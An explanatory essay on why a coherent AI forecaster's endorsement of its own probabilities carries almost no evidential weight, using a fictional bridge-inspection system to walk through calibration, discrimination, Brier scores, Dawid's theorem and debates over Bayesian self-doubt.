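# Why an AI's Confidence in Its Own Probabilities Is Not Evidence, and What to Test Instead

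## The question an overseer asks, and the terms needed to answer it

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a claim that may turn out true or false. Meteorologists have issued such forecasts for decades, and AI systems now do too, mostly systems built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). People who act on these forecasts have to decide how much to trust them, and an obvious way to find out is to ask the system.

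The question is urgent because AI forecasts have become good. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on short-range questions. Superforecasters are people whose documented records are among the best in forecasting tournaments. Companies also sell AI forecasts on matters nobody can check soon, or perhaps ever. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how a vaccine mandate would change mortality compared with leaving the choice to individuals.

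### One system and what it produces

Suppose a transport department has 50 bridges due for inspection, and its head of maintenance can send a repair crew to only ten of them beforehand. She asks Gantry, a fictional AI system, how likely each bridge is to pass, and it gives 90% for every one. She then asks whether she can trust its 90% figures. Gantry replies that she can, because about nine in ten of the claims it puts at 90% come true.

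She now has 50 credences. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% sure of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Here, the probability a language model gives a claim counts as its credence, whether or not the model believes things the way a person does.

For each bridge, she also has an item-level confidence, which is the probability the system gives to one particular answer or event. This probability can vary from question to question. Gantry could have given 97% for a concrete bridge that opened last year and 60% for a rusting iron one. It gave 90% for both, so the figures don't help her decide where to send the crew.

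She also has one self-endorsement, the system's statement that its credences in general are trustworthy. It is about the source of the numbers, not any particular bridge. People can doubt an answer without doubting its source, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* illustrates the difference with two cases. Socrates lacked confidence in particular answers about virtue and justice but still trusted his way of looking for them. Descartes set out to doubt sense perception itself, and so everything he had learned through it. Like Socrates, Gantry could be nearly undecided about a bridge, putting 55% on it, and still vouch for the 55%.

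The AI could probably also argue well for its self-endorsement, but that should not impress the overseer much. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification".

### Coherence

A system is coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability and it updates them by conditioning on what it learns. Under these laws, no credence is negative, the credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the claim is true.

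The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how someone whose credences break the rules of probability can lose money. In its example, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and treats credences as fair prices for bets. This person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 together and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

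Conditioning takes a slightly longer example. Suppose one bridge carries a sensor that may report a crack, and Gantry spreads its credence over four possibilities:

| | Sensor reports a crack | Sensor reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge passes | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Bridge fails | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The top row adds up to Gantry's usual 0.90. When the sensor reports a crack, Gantry sets the right-hand column to zero and divides the remaining entries, 0.06 and 0.08, by their sum, 0.14, so that they add up to 1. Its credence that the bridge will pass falls from 0.90 to about 0.43.

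Coherence requires Gantry's credences to be consistent with each other, but not to match the bridges' actual results. If Gantry puts 0.9 on "pass" and 0.1 on "fail" for each of the 50 bridges and only five pass, its credences were badly wrong but still coherent. Each pair summed to 1, and no bookmaker could have locked in a profit against it.

Learning may not fix a bad start, because what a coherent system learns from an observation depends on its prior, the credences it held beforehand. In the encyclopedia's example, somebody spends a day in the field and sees a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on the prior, a coherent observer could become more or less confident that the next raven will be black. Similarly, a Gantry with the wrong sort of prior could see a hundred bridges pass and grow more confident that the next would fail, without breaking any law of probability. Subjective Bayesians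 permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add a long-controversial norm, roughly that credence should be spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favor some of them. On either view, an overseer who knows only that a system is coherent knows very little about how often it is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if a share *p* of the claims to which it gives probability *p* turn out to be true. Gantry's 90% figures are calibrated on this batch if 45 of its 50 bridges pass, but not if only 31 (62%) pass.

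A model can be well calibrated and still be wrong most of the time. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models working in African languages, gives the example of a model that has a calibration error close to zero because it gets 30% of its answers right and reports 30% confidence in every one.

A program can also be calibrated without any information about the individual case. Suppose the head of maintenance can see from past records that nine in ten of the department's bridges have passed. A program that prints "90%" next to every bridge's name, without data on any of them, will be calibrated for as long as that base rate holds. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day.

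She lacks discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a rival to Gantry puts 95% on 40 of the bridges, of which 38 pass, and 70% on the other ten, of which seven pass. The total is still 45 passes and five failures, and the rival is as well calibrated as Gantry. But a crew sent to the ten bridges the rival rated at 70% will find three of the five bad ones, while a crew that follows Gantry has to pick ten at random and will find one on average.

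The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Both systems in effect answered "pass" for every bridge, so they were right about the 45 bridges that passed and wrong about the five that failed, which makes 225 pairs. The rival gave the right answer higher confidence in 114 pairs, equal confidence in 97 and lower confidence in 14, for a score of 0.72. Gantry gave both answers equal confidence in all 225 pairs, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

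A score of 0.72 is typical for a language model. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most scores fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong a quarter of the time and scored 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, a user would also have to discard 52% of its correct answers.

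Real models' stated confidence can vary almost as little as Gantry's. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six language models guessing writers' ages, found that DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 on a scale of 100, with a standard deviation of about five points. A user who saw only those scores would have had little reason to prefer one answer to another. Three of the other models reported higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. This is one unusual task, and models may do better on others.

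The opposite failure is also possible. A system could put 99% on the 45 bridges that pass and 98% on the five that fail. It ranks every passing bridge above every failing one, so its discrimination score is a perfect 1, yet none of the claims it put at 98% came true. Someone who knew about this pattern could use it to find all five bad bridges, but someone who took 98% at face value would leave them alone.

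Comparing forecasts with outcomes on subsets of cases makes calibration a harder test and closes some of the gap between the two ideas. Dawid allows any subset, provided that the tester picks it using only what the forecaster could have known beforehand. Suppose the ten bridges that the rival marked down are the ten oldest, and Gantry had their ages on file. Gantry forecast 90% for those ten, but only 70% passed. Its forecasts were therefore calibrated for the batch as a whole but twenty points too high for a group that anyone might have thought to check.

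### The Brier score

Overseers often want a single number that reflects both properties. The most common is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability given to claim *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who gives every claim 50% scores 0.25.

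For Gantry, the 45 bridges that passed contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the five that failed contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each. The total is 4.5, and dividing by 50 gives 0.09. The rival's total is 4.0, which gives 0.08. Both were calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from the rival's better discrimination. In the version where only five bridges passed, Gantry scores 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every bridge a probability of 0.5.

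The score is named after Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, who described it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and must be halved to match the ones above. He scored ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 after halving. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 after halving.

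Brier's forecasts show more skill than Gantry's, even though Gantry's score of 0.09 is slightly better than Brier's halved 0.095. It is easier to score well on bridges that pass nine times in ten than on rain that falls three times in ten, so a forecaster should be compared with the base rate on the same questions. Brier's forecasts score less than half the base rate's error, while Gantry's only equal it.

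Squared error also roughly shows how much coherence improves accuracy. In the earlier example, a person has credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. Lowering both by 0.025 makes them sum to 1 and reduces the total squared error by 0.00125, whether the claim is true or false. Some philosophers defend the laws of probability by appealing to guaranteed improvements of this kind. But this improvement is very small compared with the gap between 0.09 and 0.73, the scores of two equally coherent sets of forecasts.

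### What counts as evidence

The last term is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives it an exact meaning. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In the form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the rule is:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. In the bridge example, the odds of failure before the sensor's report were 0.10 to 0.90, or 1 to 9. A bridge that will fail sets off the sensor with probability 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, and one that will pass sets it off with probability 0.06/0.90, or about 0.067, so the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying the earlier odds by 12 gives odds of 12 to 9, a probability of failure of about 0.57,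 which agrees with the 0.43 for passing in the table.

If the sensor is broken and reports a crack on every bridge, the report is equally likely whether or not the bridge is cracked. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 is not evidence, however alarming it is.

The head of maintenance can apply the rule to Gantry itself. Suppose she is unsure whether its 90% claims come true nine times in ten or six times in ten. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favor of nine in ten, and each failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, which is 4 to 1 in favor of six in ten. Inspection results are therefore evidence about Gantry, and a failure shifts the odds more than a pass does.

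She has to apply the same formula to Gantry's endorsement of its own figures. She needs to know how probable it was that Gantry would say its figures were reliable if they were, and how probable if they were not. The second probability is the difficult one, because Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, and his proof does not assume that the forecasts are good.

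## Why a coherent forecaster approves of its own probabilities

### Dawid's theorem

Dawid had in mind weather forecasters, who make one forecast a day and learn each outcome before making the next. Suppose, similarly, that inspectors visit one bridge a day and Gantry receives every past result before giving a probability for the next bridge. Gantry has one probability distribution over the whole sequence of results, and it makes each day's forecast by conditioning that distribution on everything it has learned so far.

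A tester then picks some bridges and compares their forecasts with their results. The tester may use any rule, such as "every bridge that Gantry put at about 90%", and may even make up the rule along the way, as long as they decide on each bridge before its result comes in.

Under the theorem, Gantry must assign probability 1 to the claim that, if the test set grows without limit, the gap between its average forecast and the share of bridges that pass this test will shrink to zero. For example, it must assign probability 1 to the claim that, among the bridges it gave a 90% chance of passing, the share that pass will approach 90%.

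The proof adds up Gantry's errors in a particular way. Number the bridges in the test set 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *pₙ* be the forecast for the *n*th bridge, and let *oₙ* be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so that the error is *oₙ* − *pₙ*. When Gantry forecasts 90%, it thinks the error will be 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1, which averages out to zero. Now divide each error by its place in the sequence and keep a running total:

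$$U_k = \sum_{n=1}^{k} \frac{o_n - p_n}{n}$$

Gantry's probabilities give the next term an average of zero, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call a running total with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets.

This total cannot wander far. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, and dividing an error by *n* divides its variance by *n*². The variance of the total therefore never exceeds

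$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41$$

A martingale whose variance stays below a fixed limit converges with probability 1, so Gantry assigns probability 1 to the total settling to a finite value.

Kronecker's lemma, a standard result about infinite series, implies that if the total settles down, the plain average of the errors must go to zero. To see why, suppose that Gantry's 90% claims kept coming true only 70% of the time. The average error would stay at −0.2, and the total would behave like −0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) and fall without limit, an outcome to which Gantry has already given probability 0.

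This proof uses only Gantry's own probabilities and averages, so it holds even if Gantry's probabilities for bridges are badly wrong.

### A bad record does not shake the certainty

Suppose that one version of Gantry forecasts 90% every day, regardless of earlier results, and that only 31 of the first 50 bridges pass. Before the first inspection, it assigned a probability of about one in seven million to a record at least this bad. Yet it still forecasts 90% for the 51st bridge, and it still assigns probability 1 to its 90% claims coming true 90% of the time in the long run. A forecaster that gives the same probability after every possible record treats the results as independent, so under its model the failures carry no information about later bridges.

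A coherent system can learn much better than this. Dawid describes a forecaster that starts by spreading its credence evenly over every possible long-run rate. After *r* passes in *n* inspections, it gives the next pass a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 31 passes in 50, that is 32/52, or about 62%. A Gantry that works this way learns from the failures, but it is exactly as certain of its calibration as the stubborn one, because coherence requires that certainty however much the forecasts change.

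An engineer who saw the stubborn Gantry's record might start reading every "90%" as "62%". Dawid showed that Gantry cannot coherently make the same correction. Its 90% was already its probability given the whole record, including the failures, so adopting 62% would mean holding two probabilities for the same event on the same information.

Dawid did not welcome this result. He thought forecasters should treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would an outside statistical system, and change or drop them when they conflict with the facts. He also admitted that doing so is incoherent and not guaranteed to work better.

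This certainty depends on feedback. In the original example, Gantry forecast all 50 bridges at once. It could coherently assign a 90% chance that the inspectors are lenient and will pass every bridge, and a 10% chance that they are strict and will fail every bridge. Each bridge then has a 90% chance of passing, and the expected number of passes is 45, but Gantry gives zero probability to a 90% pass rate because either all the bridges will pass or none will. So a coherent system can doubt its calibration on a batch if it treats the results as connected. Dawid reports a similar conclusion by Harrison, who argued in 1977 that people unsure of their own calibration will never see two events as independent.

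### What a system must think of a credence it knows it has

A related result needs no long run at all and applies to one claim at one moment. Let *A* be the claim that a certain bridge will pass, and let *P* stand for Gantry's credences. Then, if Gantry is coherent and knows its own credences,

$$P(A \mid P(A) = x) = x$$

In words, a coherent forecaster's credence in *A*, on the supposition that its credence in *A* is *x*, is *x*. Philosophers call this synchronic reflection. It is less trivial than it may look, because nobody has to satisfy the matching condition for someone else's credences. For example, the head of maintenance could think that a bridge has a 60% chance of passing, given that Gantry puts it at 90%.

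*Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) sets out the derivation, assuming that the agent is certain and correct about what its credences are. Suppose Gantry's credence in *A* is 0.9. Gantry is then certain that its credence is 0.9. Conditioning on something already certain changes nothing, so Gantry's credence in *A*, given that its credence in *A* is 0.9, is still 0.9. Gantry gives probability 0 to having any other credence in *A*, and the usual definition of conditional probability does not cover suppositions with probability 0.

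This rules out some harsh judgments of oneself. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defined an anti-expert about a claim as someone who either believes it when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. People can easily think a colleague is an anti-expert. But if they believe a claim and know that they believe it, they cannot consistently think they are anti-experts about it, because they would then have to think the claim is false.

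Milder doubts run into the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt considers an agent who accepts the following inequality, which it labels "I'm not perfect":

$$P\big[(P(A) > 0.99 \text{ and } A \text{ is false}) \text{ or } (P(A) < 0.01 \text{ and } A \text{ is true})\big] > 0.05$$

This agent thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is badly wrong about *A*, meaning that either its credence is above 0.99 and *A* is false, or its credence is below 0.01 and *A* is true. Suppose its credence in *A* is 0.995 and it knows this. It then gives the second possibility probability 0. Since it is certain that its credence is above 0.99, it must give the first possibility the same probability it gives to *A* being false, which is 0.005. It therefore cannot coherently think the chance that it is badly wrong is more than 5%.

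Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, proved general limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a subject. They distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth very well, from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. In their view, someone who gets the second kind of news should conclude "I have been an anti-expert" and change those beliefs, so that "I am an anti-expert" is never true of their current beliefs.

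The encyclopedia's objection is that this leaves the change without a reason. Suppose a doctor diagnoses an embolism, then realizes she has been awake for 36 hours. If she thinks only her past self was unreliable, she has no reason to revise her present judgment. Admitting that her present judgment is poor would give her a reason, but it would also make her incoherent. To stay coherent, she must either revise without a reason or ignore the evidence. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, accepts such an admission and describes cases where real people become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts.

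Christensen instead attacks the assumption of perfect self-knowledge. Suppose psychologists with a good way of measuring credences tell him that, like most people raised in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should take them seriously. But even if he does have this credence, the chance that he is the Messiah is surely below one in a million, since so many other people have it too. He therefore violates reflection, and is right to do so. Christensen thinks an ideally rational agent would be in the same position, because even an agent with perfect insight into its own credences should not be certain that its insight is perfect.

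There is a betting argument on the other side, but Christensen concludes that the loss it relies on is no sign of irrationality. Suppose an agent's credence in *A* is 0.5, but it is only 20% sure of this, and its credence in *A* given that its credence is 0.5 is 0.1. A bookie who knows all this can sell it three bets: one on what its credence is, one on *A* that is called off unless its credence is 0.5, and one on *A* at even odds. The agent considers each bet fair, but with the stakes in Christensen's example it loses £3.20 whether or not *A* is true. However, the bookie has to know the agent's real credence to choose these bets, and the agent doesn't know it. If the agent's credence had been something else and *A* had been true, the same three bets would have made it money.

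So a coherent agent can doubt its own credence if it is unsure what that credence is. But according to the encyclopedia, the closer a coherent agent comes to perfect knowledge of its credences, the more nearly it satisfies reflection. A system that can read back the probability it has just printed has little uncertainty about its credence, so it has little room for this kind of doubt.

### Why it ranks its own credence first

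The first two results concern calibration and single claims, and a third compares a system with its rivals. The philosopher David Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, called a method of forming beliefs immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He argued that adopting any other kind would be unreasonable. His later note, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, explains that anyone who trusts a modest method should trust its estimate that a rival is more accurate, and so should replace the method.

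With the Brier score, immodesty follows from a line of algebra. Suppose that a system has credence *p* in a claim and considers reporting *q*. It thinks the claim will be true with probability *p*, for a score of (*q* − 1)², and false with probability 1 − *p*, for a score of *q*². Its expected score is

$$p(q-1)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the system's own credence has a better expected score, calculated from *p*, than any other number. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and they matter to overseers because they reward honest reports.

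A system that is 95% sure of a claim expects a score of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. If such claims come true only 70% of the time, its average score will be (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.2725. That is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. But a rival with a credence of 0.70 would not persuade it to change, because each of the two expects to win:

| | Expected score of a 95% report | Expected score of a 70% report |
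|---|---|---|
| By a system with credence 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.1100 |
| By a system with credence 0.70 | 0.2725 | 0.2100 |

When a system calculates its expected score from its own credence *p*, the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on how close *p* is to 0 or 1. The expected score is 0.24 for a credence of 60% and 0.0099 for a credence of 99%. If a fault made a coherent system's credences more extreme, the expected score it calculates from them would improve.

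Immodesty also depends partly on how philosophers have chosen to measure accuracy. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, considers a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and measures inaccuracy by distance from the truth, without squaring. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads then expects an inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 from that credence, but only 0.4 from a credence of 1. They would therefore expect to be more accurate if they replaced a sensible credence with unreasonable certainty. Christensen notes that defenders of immodesty use other measures for this reason, especially the Brier score. There are also independent arguments for the Brier score.

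Whether a forecaster ranks itself first also depends on which rivals it is compared with. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo, 2023) includes rivals that have opinions about fewer claims. Gantry puts 0.9 on "pass" and 0.1 on "fail", and expects its squared errors on the two to total 0.18. A program whose only opinion is that the bridge will either pass or fail is certain to score a perfect zero. Gantry would therefore expect a better score if it had no opinion about which will happen. That is a reason to compare systems only on the same questions, where Gantry still ranks itself first.

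Lewis found that an immodest method can still be a bad one. He studied a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in which a number called lambda sets how slowly a forecaster moves from its starting probabilities to the frequencies it observes. Under certain assumptions, exactly one method in the family is immodest. Sometimes it is the one with lambda equal to zero, which forecasts the observed frequency. After seeing one bridge inspected and passed, it would give the next bridge a 100% chance of passing. Lewis thought nobody should adopt this method, and he took the result as a reason to reconsider his assumptions, including the measure of accuracy.

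### How little coherence asks for

The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but didn't find it troubling. He called coherence "a very mild set of constraints on a person's beliefs". His example is a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent and certain of being perfectly calibrated, but Kadane expected that within days the weather would do something the person had thought impossible.

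Kadane also doubted that anyone could have the kind of distribution the theorem requires. A forecaster would have to list everything they might ever learn, including meteorological theories nobody has thought of yet, and say in advance how each discovery would change each forecast. They would also have to remember everything. People can only approximate such a distribution, and because they are not fully coherent, they can suspect that they approximated it badly.

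*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that no distribution can learn from its mistakes well enough to be calibrated whatever happens. Dawid had left open the possibility of such a distribution, which would have reconciled coherence with a realistic view of one's record because its certainty of being calibrated would be justified. An inspector who sees each of Gantry's forecasts and then rigs the chance of a pass could, for example, set the chance to 10% when Gantry forecasts 90% and to 80% when it forecasts 30%. If the inspector's rule always gives a chance different from the forecast, Gantry is miscalibrated at every probability it uses. If Gantry adapts, the inspector applies the same rule to the new forecasts.

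The inspector's trick works against any forecasting system, coherent or not. The only difference is that a coherent system assigns probability zero to the trick happening to it.

### The charge of arrogance

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this certainty counts against the whole Bayesian account of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His argument also uses a relative of Dawid's theorem, which Joseph Doob published in 1953. Doob's theorem implies that a coherent agent is certain that, as evidence comes in, its credence in a hypothesis about the whole infinite record will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false.

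Suppose that Gantry watches an endless record of passes and failures and has to judge whether the record will eventually repeat a fixed pattern forever. Any finite record is compatible with either answer. If Gantry is open-minded, meaning that no finite record can settle its opinion for good, then someone could choose results that push its credence above one half, then below it, and so on forever. Belot shows that such records are typical, in a topological sense, but Gantry has to give them a total probability of zero.

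"Typical" can be defined here by a game in which two players take turns extending a record, each adding as many results as they like. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the finished record has it, whatever the first player does. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot gives the second player the aim of ruining a forecaster's calibration.

On every turn, the second player writes "fail" whenever the forecast is 50% or more and "pass" whenever it is less, continuing until either the high forecasts or the low ones are off by at least a quarter on average. However well the forecaster does on the first player's turns, the second player's next turn brings the error back to at least a quarter. Every forecasting system is therefore miscalibrated on typical records, and Belot objects to a theory of rationality that makes every coherent forecaster certain of being an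 exception.

How worrying this is depends on whether topologically typical records are likely. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but records that do this are topologically negligible. In typical records, the share of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. A transport department has little reason to expect its bridges to behave like that, so Belot's result is better evidence that certainty is unjustified than that failure is likely.

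Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry goes away if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. Over a finite stretch, a coherent system gives a bad record some probability. The stubborn Gantry gives a probability of about one in 40 to 40 or fewer of its next 50 bridges passing. That probability follows from its 90% forecast, so it allows for bad luck but not for the forecast being wrong. If the bad record occurs, Gantry's forecast will still be that 90% of the following 50 pass.

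### Modesty without countable additivity

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2016) allows coherent agents a wider range of probabilities by dropping a rule called countable additivity. Under this rule, if the possibilities in an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti objected to the rule with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. If the lottery is fair, every ticket must have the same probability. If that probability were positive, the sum would be infinite, so it must be zero. But then the rule gives a total of zero, even though some ticket has to win. De Finetti thought that people should be free to consider such a lottery fair, so he rejected the rule and kept only the ordinary one for finite lists.

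The proofs of certainty require countable additivity, and without it a coherent agent can expect to fail. In Elga's example, the agent considers the hypothesis that the long-run frequency is exactly 90%, and is certain that its credence will converge on the wrong answer.

Nielsen and Stewart extend this defense. They read Belot as asking only that modesty be permissible, and they show that a great many finitely additive distributions are modest about every topologically typical way of failing. They also show that any ordinary distribution has a modest twin, which agrees with it about every finite record but gives probability 1 to every typical set of infinite records. Given Belot's result on calibration, Gantry could therefore have a twin that assigns probability 1 to its own calibration breaking down again and again, forever. The twin would still give the same forecast as Gantry for every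 bridge after every possible record, so the head of maintenance could never tell which of the two she had bought.

In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) argue that modesty of this kind is not worth having. One of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions mixes an ordinary distribution with a very strange one. If the strange one has a weight of 20%, the agent starts out giving a 20% chance to becoming certain of a falsehood about a particular hypothesis. As soon as the results depart from one special sequence, the agent's credences become those of the ordinary, immodest distribution. It ends up certain but can't tell whether it is certain of a truth or a falsehood, so its earlier doubt doesn't affect any of its decisions. The modest twins have a different problem. They begin certain that the frequency will swing forever between 0 and 1, and no finite record can change their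 minds.

Dawid also assumed countable additivity, but he believed that dropping it would not change his general conclusion, suitably interpreted. For practical purposes, he seems to have been right. The probabilities of Gantry's twin allow for miscalibration in the infinite long run, but for any date fixed in advance, they imply the same expected calibration as Gantry's do.

### Doubt that goes into the number

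A more useful kind of self-doubt concerns whether a credence is a rational response to the evidence. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, imagines Jane, who has a credence of 0.5 in some hypothesis. A reliable friend tells her that her tea almost certainly contained a drug that makes people's credences too high or too low without their noticing. The tea was not actually drugged. Jane knows that her credence is 0.5, but she should now be unsure whether 0.5 is rational. She has no more reason to raise it than to lower it, so she keeps it at 0.5.

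Jane can have her doubt and still be coherent, and she can still rank 0.5 above every other number she could name. Carr argues that theories that try to derive every rule of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy have trouble allowing for Jane, because an ideal agent could work out which credences that pursuit requires and would then have nothing to be unsure about. Carr suggests changing how these theories describe the choices open to a believer.

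Evidence of unreliability can change the credence itself when it shows whether that credence is too high or too low. Christensen's 2026 paper gives the example of someone doing a calculation while short of oxygen. People in this state feel clear-headed but, in the example, get the right answer only about one time in six. Someone who learns they are in this state should lower their credence in their answer to about 1/6, however obvious the answer seems.

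Christensen's main character, a philosophy student called Modini, is 95% confident of one answer to a famous puzzle in decision theory. She then learns that only a little over 70% of decision theorists agree, and lowers her confidence to 75%. She has taken her own fallibility seriously, but she is still immodest in Lewis's sense. She now expects a Brier score of 0.1875 from her new credence and 0.2275 from her old one, where lower is better.

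Modini's modesty is itself a controversial philosophical view, so she should be modest about it too. If enough able people tell her that rational believers ignore their own fallibility, she may end up in the awkward position of keeping her 75% while thinking it irrational. One defense is that she expects 75% to be more accurate than the 95% that these people would call rational. Christensen rejects this defense, because someone who measured accuracy by plain distance could rationally stay at 75% despite expecting 95% to be more accurate (an expected inaccuracy of 0.275, against 0.375 for 75%). He thinks Modini needs no defense, because learning that a belief is "irrational" calls for a change only when it is also a sign of a problem such as bad arithmetic or a bad inference, and being told that she is too humble isn't a sign of such a problem.

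Gantry could be modest in Modini's way. If it learned that systems like it tend to be overconfident about old iron bridges, it could lower its forecast for one such bridge from 90% to 62%. It would still say yes if asked whether the head of maintenance could trust the new figure.

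## What that approval is worth to someone else

The head of maintenance doesn't share Gantry's probabilities, so she can take seriously a possibility that Gantry has to rule out. Suppose she is considering two hypotheses and gives each a probability of 50%. Either 90% of the bridges that Gantry gives a 90% chance of passing do pass, or only 70% of them do. She asks Gantry whether she can trust its 90% figures.

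Gantry will say yes whether its figures are good or bad, because by Dawid's theorem a coherent forecaster that sees its results is certain of its long-run calibration. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are therefore 1, so the ratio is 1 and her odds, which were even before she asked, stay even.

Inspections can move her a long way. Suppose inspectors visit 50 bridges that Gantry put at 90%, and 45 pass. If the results are independent of each other once the true pass rate is fixed, the likelihood ratio is

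$$\frac{0.9^{45} \times 0.1^{5}}{0.7^{45} \times 0.3^{5}} \approx 336$$

in favor of the 90% hypothesis. If only 36 pass, the same calculation gives about 560 to 1 in favor of 70%. The evidence changes sides between 40 and 41 passes, and near that point it is weak. With 41 passes, it favors 90% by only 1.5 to 1.

### If the system might have said no

An actual system may be slightly incoherent, or its maker may have trained it to sound humble, so she can't be certain that it will vouch for itself. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that it will, averaged over both hypotheses. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the 90% figures are good, and let *E* be the event that the system vouches for them. Bayes' rule gives

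$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

because *P*(*E* | *H*) cannot be more than 1. With *P*(*H*) = 0.5 and *P*(*E*) = 0.95, the limit is 0.526. So hearing the system vouch for itself can raise her belief in it from 50% to 52.6% at most. It gets that far only if a good system always vouches for itself and a bad one does so 90% of the time. Even then, she would learn more from watching one bridge pass:

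| What she observes | Likelihood ratio, 90% against 70% | Her belief in the 90% hypothesis, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A coherent system vouches for itself | 1 | 50% |
| A system that had a 95% chance of vouching for itself does so | at most 1.11 | at most 52.6% |
| One bridge passes | 1.29 | 56% |
| One bridge fails | 0.33 | 25% |
| 45 of 50 bridges pass | 336 | 99.7% |
| 36 of 50 bridges pass | 0.0018 | 0.2% |

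To use this bound, she needs only the overall rate at which systems like hers vouch for themselves. She doesn't have to know how the answers of good and bad systems differ. She can estimate that rate by asking many systems, without checking any forecasts.

The bound also covers longer conversations. She might ask the question ten times in different words, or ask Gantry for a detailed defense of its methods. If there was a 95% chance that she would get ten yeses, or an impressive defense, then getting them can't raise her probability above 52.6% either. If the defense mentions something she can check, such as a file of old forecasts and their results, she should check it and use the file as her evidence.

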